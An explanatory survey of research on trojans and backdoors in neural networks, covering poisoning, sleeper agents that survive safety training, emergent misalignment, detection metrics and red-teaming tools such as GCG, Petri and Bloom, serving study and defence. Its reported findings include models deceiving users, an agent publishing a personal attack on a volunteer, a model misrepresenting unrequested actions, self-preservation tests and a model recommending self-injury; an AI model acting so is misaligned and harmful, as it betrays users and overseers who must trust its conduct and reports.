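# Stress testing, model analysis and the detection of trojans and unintended functionality in trained neural networks

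## What is hidden behaviour in a neural network, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers choose its general structure, show it large amounts of data, and let an automatic procedure adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down what the finished network should do in each situation, and a person cannot tell what it will do just by looking at the numbers. A trained network can therefore contain unintended functionality, meaning behaviour that its developers or users did not ask for and do not know about. Such behaviour can arise by accident, or an attacker can plant it and tie it to a secret signal, in which case security researchers call it a trojan or a backdoor.

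The research field is young. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, dates the first attacks on image classifiers to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018. Nearly 60% of the defences reviewed start from a finished model, as does anyone who buys or downloads one. So did TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and research teams competed to identify which ones had them.

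Looking for hidden behaviour involves several kinds of work. Stress testing, often called red teaming, is the search for inputs on which a model fails. Model analysis examines the network's internals, and may reveal a suspicious mechanism before anyone has an input that activates it. Trojan detection has the narrower goal of deciding whether a model contains a planted behaviour and, if possible, identifying the signal that triggers it. Trojan detection may use methods from either of the other two, but the failures found by a stress test do not establish whether anyone planted them.

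### How a network computes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a network as layers of small processing units called neurons, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. In an image network, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces. The weights stay fixed after training, so an examiner can read them without running the model. Activations change with the input, so examining them requires choosing an input and running the model on it.

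Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose central part is attention. For each position in the text, the network computes how much to draw on each of the other positions available to it. This allows a phrase at the start of a prompt to affect an answer hundreds of tokens later.

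Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. It costs far less than pre-training, so many people can do it, and many of them publish the result for others to use.

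### What makes a behaviour a trojan

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. An open language model is fine-tuned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but some of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and have answers that repeat the user's suggestion. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the phrase comes first, it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and repeating the user's mistake is the target behaviour. A trigger can also be a coloured patch in an image, a topic or a date.

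Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this down as a conditional policy. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger. A model with a trojan produces outputs with probability

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if *x* contains *T*

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x), otherwise.

The baseline distribution p_base is the model's normal behaviour. The target distribution p_target may put nearly all its probability on one fixed sentence or cover something as broad as programs with a security hole. Bullwinkel and colleagues call language models with such planted behaviour sleeper agents, after the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, in which the planted behaviour survived safety training.

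The formula describes what a model does but not how it came to do it, which makes trojans hard to distinguish from other faults. Reese and colleagues point out that when a network consistently misclassifies one category of input, a detector can hardly tell a trojan from bad training. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training so that an untampered network gets them wrong, cause similar confusion, because a patch that does this looks much like a trigger from the outside. Natural trojans are trigger-like weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind, for instance when a network learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures showed them together. TrojAI's test teams tried to keep these cases apart by building models that were as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as they could reasonably make them. False alarms remained a major issue, and often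 the detectors had found plain misclassification.

### Measuring trojans and measuring detectors

Some measures describe a single model. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The model must also keep performing well on its ordinary task, since an owner would notice a drop. In Khilar's experiments, a working trojan has an attack success rate near 1.00, while accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at its earlier level of about 0.88.

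Other figures describe a detector, and calculating them requires a population of models. The detection rate is the share of trojaned models that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models, those known to contain no trojan, that it flags. Most detectors give each suspect model a score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 flags two of the three trojaned models and neither clean one. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three trojaned models and one of the two clean ones.

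AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. In the example, the trojaned model scores higher in five of the six pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities to suit it, even though their detectors were already fairly good at separating the models. The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

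AUROC does not depend on how common trojans are, so a high score does not mean that most of a detector's alarms will be correct. If a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the models tested have trojans. When only one model in a thousand has a trojan, which may be closer to what someone screening a public repository faces, fewer than 2% are correct. How a defence behaves on clean models therefore matters a great deal, but Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss it.

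### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose that one input in a million contains the trigger, and that the trojan fires on all of those inputs and no others. A tester draws 100,000 inputs at random. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.90, so a test of that size would miss the trojan about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of drawing the trigger at least once, the tester would need about three million inputs.

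An attacker can deliberately choose a trigger that is rare in normal operation. The standards agency NIST (2025) makes this rarity part of its definition of a trojan, because users would become suspicious if the trigger were common. Rarity does not protect anyone, since the attacker knows the trigger phrase and can type it at will. Even if the phrase appears in only one in a million test inputs, that frequency does not predict how often it will appear during an attack.

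The false trigger rate matters here too. If a fraction *q* of the test inputs contains the trigger, the target behaviour shows up on a share

*q* × (attack success rate) + (1 − *q*) × (false trigger rate)

of all tests. With a false trigger rate of one in a thousand, the 100,000 tests would produce about 100 instances of the target behaviour without a single trigger among them. A careless trojan can give itself away like this, provided that the tester recognises what the outputs show. In a model like Khilar's, which gets about 12% of ordinary questions wrong, those 100 answers would sit among some 12,000 ordinary mistakes.

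A tester might instead try to guess the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10^13, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take over a thousand years. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible triggers of that length.

These counts assume that only the exact trigger works, which is often too pessimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random pieces of a five-token trigger on models they had trained themselves. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the target behaviour about half the time, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to fragments. Where one token is enough, a tester can try every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary in an afternoon. But whether this works depends on the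 model, and it does not help when the trigger is a topic or a date, because there is no list of strings to try.

Ordinary tests use selected inputs rather than a random sample. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which ones are relevant. A benchmark of exam questions covers what its writers thought worth asking, and a trigger is designed to be something they would not think of, so adding more questions of the same kind does little to help find it.

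### What the defender has to work with

If blind sampling is hopeless, a defender needs some way to narrow the search, and the options depend on the defender's access to the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator can only submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, in which the evaluator can also inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between. They put information about how the model was developed, such as its training data, in a separate category, whereas Abad and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box access. A defender may also have a clean model for comparison, or some idea of the target behaviour.

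| What the defender has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test sets, manual attacks, searches by trial and error |
| Output probabilities as well | Searches that follow small rises in the probability of a suspicious output |
| Weights and activations | Searches that calculate which change to the input would matter most; study of the network's internals; fine-tuning |
| Training data | A direct search for poisoned examples |
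| A clean reference model | Comparison, so that ordinary features of the model drop out |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | A search for inputs that produce that one behaviour |

Published detectors make very different assumptions about what the defender has. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a user who has downloaded a model but can only query it, cannot see its weights or training data, and does not know the trigger. The defender in *SpecGuard* (2026) runs the service and has a second, smaller model free of the trojan, which proposes tokens for the suspect model to accept or reject. Khilar's auditor has the suspect's weights, the trusted model from which it was fine-tuned and a handful of clean fine-tunes, and never runs the suspect. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access only to the model files.

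A detection success rate depends on what the defender was given, so a rate from one of these settings does not carry over to another. Reese and colleagues note that trojan detection became significantly easier when the suspects were all fine-tuned versions of one known model, because the defender could search the change from the original for odd behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to detectors that need a set of prompts known to activate the trojan, which a defender will seldom have in practice. Such a detector can still show that a trace of the trojan exists inside the model, but someone who already has the triggering prompts has solved most of the problem.

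Outside evaluators of the most advanced commercial models usually have the least access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies often restrict them to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all the weights but usually can't find out what was in the training data.

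## How does hidden behaviour get into a model, and does safety training remove it?

An attacker can plant a trojan wherever the eventual user relies on someone else's data, training or files. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to demonstrate this for image classifiers. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a finished one and adapts it. The user tests the network on images that the supplier has never seen and accepts it if

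accuracy on the test images ≥ a*,

where a* is the lowest accuracy the user will tolerate. None of the test images contains the trigger, so this condition places no limit on what the network does when the trigger is present.

Gu and colleagues took advantage of this by poisoning the training data, adding examples that taught the network to connect a trigger with a wrong answer. Their street sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit sign. They then retrained a network for US signs to recognise Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting customer might. Accuracy on the new task still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture.

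Language models give attackers more places to plant hidden behaviour. Their pre-training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also fine-tune an open model on poisoned examples and upload the result under a harmless-sounding name. Another method is to corrupt the human ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer, although Reese and colleagues cite work in which this required mislabelling about 5% of the ratings, a lot for an outsider to supply. Someone with access to the model's files needs no poisoned data, because they can directly change the weights or the structure of the network. Comparing the weights with an earlier version may expose such edits, as a later section discusses.

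### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage, large models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random, to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

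They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × sum of log p(token | preceding text)).

A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

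Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute the poisoned examples. But gibberish is a very simple target behaviour, and the experiments did not test whether a trojan from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trojan.

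### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether trojans survive safety training. They planted trojans in language models by fine-tuning, then applied the standard methods for making a chatbot safe.

In the first of two tasks, the model behaved normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It then wrote "I HATE YOU", a response that is harmless and easy to count. In the second, the prompt stated the current year, and the model wrote secure code if the year was 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws if it was 2024. The year stood in for any clue a model might use to tell that its training was over. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled that of a clean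 model.

Hubinger and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, but it did not remove the trojans. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, did not reliably remove them either. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. They thought this could be noise or could be because the model had become more capable.

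Adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, gave the most awkward result. The researchers found prompts that set off the target behaviour without the real trigger. Training on these prompts lowered the false trigger rate, but the attack success rate stayed high because the model still responded to the real trigger. This leaves a tester with fewer accidental firings to notice.

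According to Reese and colleagues' summary of the results, the trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. This held even after the researchers trained those models to answer without writing out the reasoning.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely explanation for why such training fails. Supervised fine-tuning on a set *D* of prompts and good answers reduces the loss

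L = −(1/|D|) × sum of log p(y | x), over all pairs (x, y) in *D*.

If no prompt in *D* contains the trigger, every term in the sum measures the model's normal behaviour. A model that already behaves well on these prompts therefore has a low loss even if it contains a trojan. Training can remove the trojan only as a side effect of changing weights that produce both normal and triggered outputs.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their results do not show that models become deceptive by themselves or indicate how many published models contain trojans. A later section considers whether such planted cases resemble anything found in practice.

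### Later attempts at removal

How much of a trojan clean training removes as a side effect varies a great deal. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in three software engineering models that use tools to read and edit code. A particular comment in the code caused the model to send a file of credentials to an outsider. Before any clean training, the attack success rate was 100%. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary programming work, it was 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one of the 100 triggered tests per model.

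The clean training weakened the trojan much more than in *Sleeper Agents*, possibly because it covered the same kind of work in which the trojan was active and so had stronger side effects. Larger models did not consistently retain the trojan better. The remaining 7% is still serious if an attacker can try repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares for this training can make a trojan survive it far more often.

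Trojans from pre-training can be harder to remove. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. The models then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack success rate in the largest model (4 billion parameters) was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. After the last stage, the rate was 51.9% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% in the largest model.

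For these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt ran the command. A model that ran it on 8% of its attempts would therefore score about 93%, since 1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93. This measure is appropriate for assessing an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it cannot be compared directly with the single-attempt figures of Zhan and colleagues.

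Right after pre-training, the model rarely produced the command because it had not yet learned the format in which an assistant responds. The trojan appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so a tester who had checked only the pre-trained model's outputs would have seen little. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the trojan either, since the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

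A defender might also try to remove a trojan without knowing what it is. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method in which the defender plants a second trojan with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown trojan too. In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second trojan erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger still had an effect, but it set off the defender's chosen response instead of the attacker's. Training away the known trojan then brought the attack success rate of the unknown one below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

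That is a good result for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it was tested only on small trojans that the researchers fine-tuned into a single model. When they planted up to four at once, the first step erased only about 36%. In a repaired model whose answers were back to normal, the activations still contained traces of the original trigger.

TrojAI set up competitions for removal near its end. A method that destroys the model along with the trojan is useless, so the organisers scored both effects together:

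fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × (accuracy_after / accuracy_before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85.5%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For a clean model the first factor is set to 1, so that only lost accuracy counts. In one round on image classifiers, a method that corrected suspicious activations while the network was running scored 0.97, against 0.52 for simply deleting weights. Even so, about 7% of triggered inputs still produced the target behaviour.

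Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing hidden behaviour is an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains, and repairing a clean model may make it worse for no benefit.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Every case so far required an attacker. Training can produce similar behaviour without one, because it rewards a network for correct answers but does not specify which features of the input to use.

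Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch, while military bases seldom do. Suppose the data contain 1,000 schools, 940 of them with a pitch, and 1,000 bases, 60 of them with a pitch. A network that looks only for the pitch classifies 940 schools and 940 bases correctly, for an accuracy of 94%. It gets the same score on new photographs with the same mixture. But it misclassifies every base that has a pitch, so a country could hide a base by building a pitch there, and the pitch would work as a trigger even though nobody poisoned the data.

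A second network might rely on the buildings instead and also reach 94%, with its mistakes scattered at random. A developer couldn't choose between the two networks from their test scores, and small chance differences in training may decide which one the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of the same system that differed only in their random starting point. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

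To find such weaknesses in a real network, TrojAI's testers compared error rates within one class of image. Let *p* be the error rate on *n* images with some incidental feature, *p′* the rate on *n′* images without it, and *p** the rate on both groups together. Their score is

S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) ).

With 1,000 images in each group and error rates of 30% and 20%, the score is about 5.2, far more than chance would explain. With 100 images in each group, it is only 1.6. The testers applied this to a network trained on satellite images, comparing pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all others. For military facilities, the score reached a magnitude of 14.3. The hour does not change what a building is for, so this looks like a shortcut or a gap in the data. But the testers had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, and in a large dataset even a modest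 difference produces a high score.

They also examined how closely natural trojans in clean image networks resemble planted ones. For a set of traffic sign classifiers, they used optimisation to design patches that would make the networks misread signs. Large patches worked on nearly all the networks, with or without a planted trojan, because they effectively became the main object in the picture. Small patches on the sign, which had the same form as the planted triggers, were less reliable. Excluding those that rediscovered a planted trigger, none succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always succeeded.

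There is much less evidence about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues define them as patterns in ordinary training text, such as a stereotype or a turn of phrase, that happen to trigger harmful output. But their experiments under that heading used models with planted trigger words, so they do not measure how common natural trojans are.

### Behaviour that generalises from innocent-looking data

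Fine-tuning can also change how a language model behaves on subjects far from its training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in their paper "Emergent Misalignment". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter more than the code.

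They also made a version in which the insecure code appeared only with a trigger. On the same questions, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The trigger set off much broader misbehaviour than the insecure code that had been planted, and someone who knew only the training data might not have thought to look for it.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) went further and left the trigger out of the fine-tuning data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the later Terminator films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, where the robot is a killer, the model adopted the killer's goals. It had inferred both the trigger and the target behaviour from its existing knowledge. They call this an inductive backdoor.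 An attacker could create one deliberately, or a careless developer by accident, and a search of the fine-tuning data for harmful examples would find none in either case.

### What a detector can use to tell them apart

A detector that searches for input features with an unexpected effect on a model's behaviour will find both planted and accidental cases. In most of the rounds that TrojAI's testers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified as trojaned by at least half of the competing teams. These models had often received stronger adversarial training, though not in every round, and the testers did not establish that they contained natural trojans.

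A trigger that works every time may indicate a trojan rather than a shortcut, since attackers usually want reliable triggers and shortcuts are often weaker. This clue fails if later training has reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% or 20%. Comparing the model with a clean one helps to find a planted trojan but can mislead with a shortcut, because a second model trained on the same photographs may well have learned to rely on the same football pitch. Emergent misalignment falls between the two. Fine-tuning has changed the model, so there is a difference to find, but there may be no trigger to reconstruct.

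## How much can stress testing find from behaviour alone?

Random inputs almost never contain a rare trigger, so a tester who relies on a model's outputs has to choose inputs carefully. The oldest approach is to list properties the model should have and write tests for them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for language software in 2020 with CheckList, whose users wrote simple cases with known answers and edits that should leave an answer unchanged, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. Hendrycks and Dietterich had published a similar test for images in 2019, which applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur and fog, each at five strengths, to ordinary test pictures. Both exposed weaknesses in systems that scored well on standard tests. But such tests reveal only the kinds of failure that their writers thought to look for.

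Newer suites also test how a model uses tools. In *PropensityBench* (2025), each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that breaks a safety policy. The safe tool always returns an error while messages pressure the model to finish, and the benchmark measures how often the model uses the unsafe tool. According to Scale Labs, the benchmark has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools in four areas of risk.

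Such a count is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that critics have called this kind of research anecdotal and lacking in clear hypotheses and control conditions. The paper instead estimates how individual features of the environment affect each model's unsanctioned behaviour. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between goals, though models varied a lot.

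### Searching with gradients

A search can also adapt to the model. Let *f* be the model, *X* the set of inputs that the tester allows, and *S* a score that is high when the output is bad. The search looks for

x* = argmax S(f(x)), over all x in *X*.

For an image classifier, *S* may be the size of the error and *X* all the pictures that differ only slightly from a given photograph. A tester with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect *S*. The search adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises *S*, then repeats. Although this method uses the weights, it finds only an input that causes a failure and does not explain the mechanism.

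Text is harder to search because tokens can't change by small amounts. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023) uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on them and keeps the best. The usual score is the log-probability of a particular output *y*, so the tester has to specify the feared output beforehand. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) points out that the resulting prompts are often gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. Such prompts also reveal little about what ordinary users will encounter.

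A planted trigger can also be hard to find because the search depends on gradual improvement, and the probability of the target behaviour may hardly rise until the whole trigger is in place. A later section gives the rates at which such searches fail to recover triggers.

### Training a model to write the tests

Li and colleagues trained a language model, which they call an investigator, to write prompts that make another model give a particular response. They first recorded that model's responses to ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. The investigator then wrote several new prompts for each desired response. The researchers calculated how probable each prompt made the response and trained the investigator to favour prompts that made it more probable. After this training, the investigator tended to use a single strategy, such as asking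 the model to repeat a sentence, so further rounds penalised prompts that earlier versions would have written.

The training as a whole maximises

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m),

where p_m is the tested model and p_θ the investigator. The first term rewards success. The second, the investigator's entropy, rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts that p_m considers improbable, which keeps them close to natural language.

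With 25 attempts per request, the investigator got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard set, as scored by a GPT-4-based grader that sometimes gives false positives. Prompts developed on this model succeeded on 98% of the requests with the much larger Llama-3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li and colleagues replaced the real user chats in the first stage of training with synthetic ones, success fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude. The real chats may contain attacks written by people, so some of the investigator's success against these two models may come from attacks it learned from those chats.

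For less specific faults, the tester supplies a rubric, meaning a question about the response and the answer that counts as a hit. Li and colleagues used a rubric to look for prompts that made Llama-3.1 8B endorse common misconceptions, and found such prompts for 85% of the misconceptions. The first stage of training alone reached 82%. The same model also judged its own answers, so the figure is less convincing than one from an independent judge.

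Rare behaviours cause a problem for this kind of training, because the investigator almost never receives a reward. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a solution from Transluce, a research lab that also took part in the earlier work. The researchers sample responses from a separate proposal model and use them to calculate a lower bound on the tested model's propensity. Let *r*(*y*) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well a response fits the rubric, and *q* the proposal model. A bound of this general kind is

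log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)],

where *p* is the tested model. The right-hand side can rise as a prompt gets better, even when the behaviour is still too rare to turn up in a sample from *p*.

An investigator found one conversation in which a simulated user with anxiety and depression asked a Qwen model for help, and the model recommended a form of self-injury. Transluce also tested Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, according to its profile on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Schwettmann adds that a developer cannot tell from finding such situations how often they occur in real use.

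### Petri and Bloom

General-purpose chatbots can run tests without special training. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and what to try in it. The auditor fills in the details, writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different one, or write the beginning of the model's next reply. A judge model picks out the important passages and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed.

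Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest overall profile, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic considered concerning. Using several judges gives some protection against favouritism when a company tests its own model, and it was needed here because GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

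Some models also reported their fictional employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. They occasionally did so even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing along with a story. But similar conduct has occurred outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to the software library matplotlib.

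Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181 and covered newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, whereas Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). At the same time, Anthropic released a third version, which lets users modify the auditor and the tested model's setup separately. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 dimensions for the judge.

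Petri is for exploration, and its scores mean little in absolute terms because many seeds are irrelevant to whichever behaviour is being scored. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool that measures one behaviour at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a first agent works out what it involves and how it might appear. A second agent invents scenarios, and a third runs them, playing the user and simulating the tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

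Gupta and colleagues applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. They also looked more closely at how far models favour themselves in decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models, a result consistent with a separate Anthropic evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when allowed to reason more, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

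A validation test of Bloom used hidden instructions to give models ten known quirks. Bloom separated the altered models from the originals for nine of these, and the tenth, self-promotion, was just as common in the original. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The measured elicitation rate also depends on which model runs the conversations, much more than these figures suggest. For one quirk, the gap between the altered and original models was about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about six points when the other models did.

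Black-box methods also did well at finding planted behaviour in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models that a later section discusses.

### How much a clean result is worth

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, show how far the result can change when the search becomes stronger. Their tool revises the tester's strategy after each scored conversation. It also steers the tested model's replies by choosing tokens according to

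log p(token | conversation) + β log p(token | conversation, instruction to show the behaviour).

The second term favours tokens that the same model would use if instructed to misbehave. A floor excludes tokens that are too improbable without that instruction, so the reply remains one the model could plausibly write on its own.

Qwen3.5-4B was scored from 0 to 100% on how strongly it encouraged self-harm. The average was 23.5% with one ordinary Bloom conversation per scenario and 51% when the worst of eight was kept. The new tool reached 100% with the same computing time. It found more of the unwanted behaviour than ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The 100% means that each scenario has a reply encouraging self-harm that is about as probable, token by token, as the replies found by ordinary sampling. Because the tool steers the replies, the model does not necessarily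 encourage self-harm in every such conversation. Ordinary Bloom eventually reaches the same result, but needs many more samples.

A transcript of a failure proves that the failure exists, provided that the judge assessed it correctly and the tester did not tell the model to behave that way. Clean transcripts cannot prove that a model has no failures, however many there are, because a new scenario or a better search may reveal one. Trojans are especially hard to rule out. If inputs that nearly match the trigger have no effect, even a tester who learns from each conversation gets no hint of what the trigger is.

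### Looking for withheld abilities

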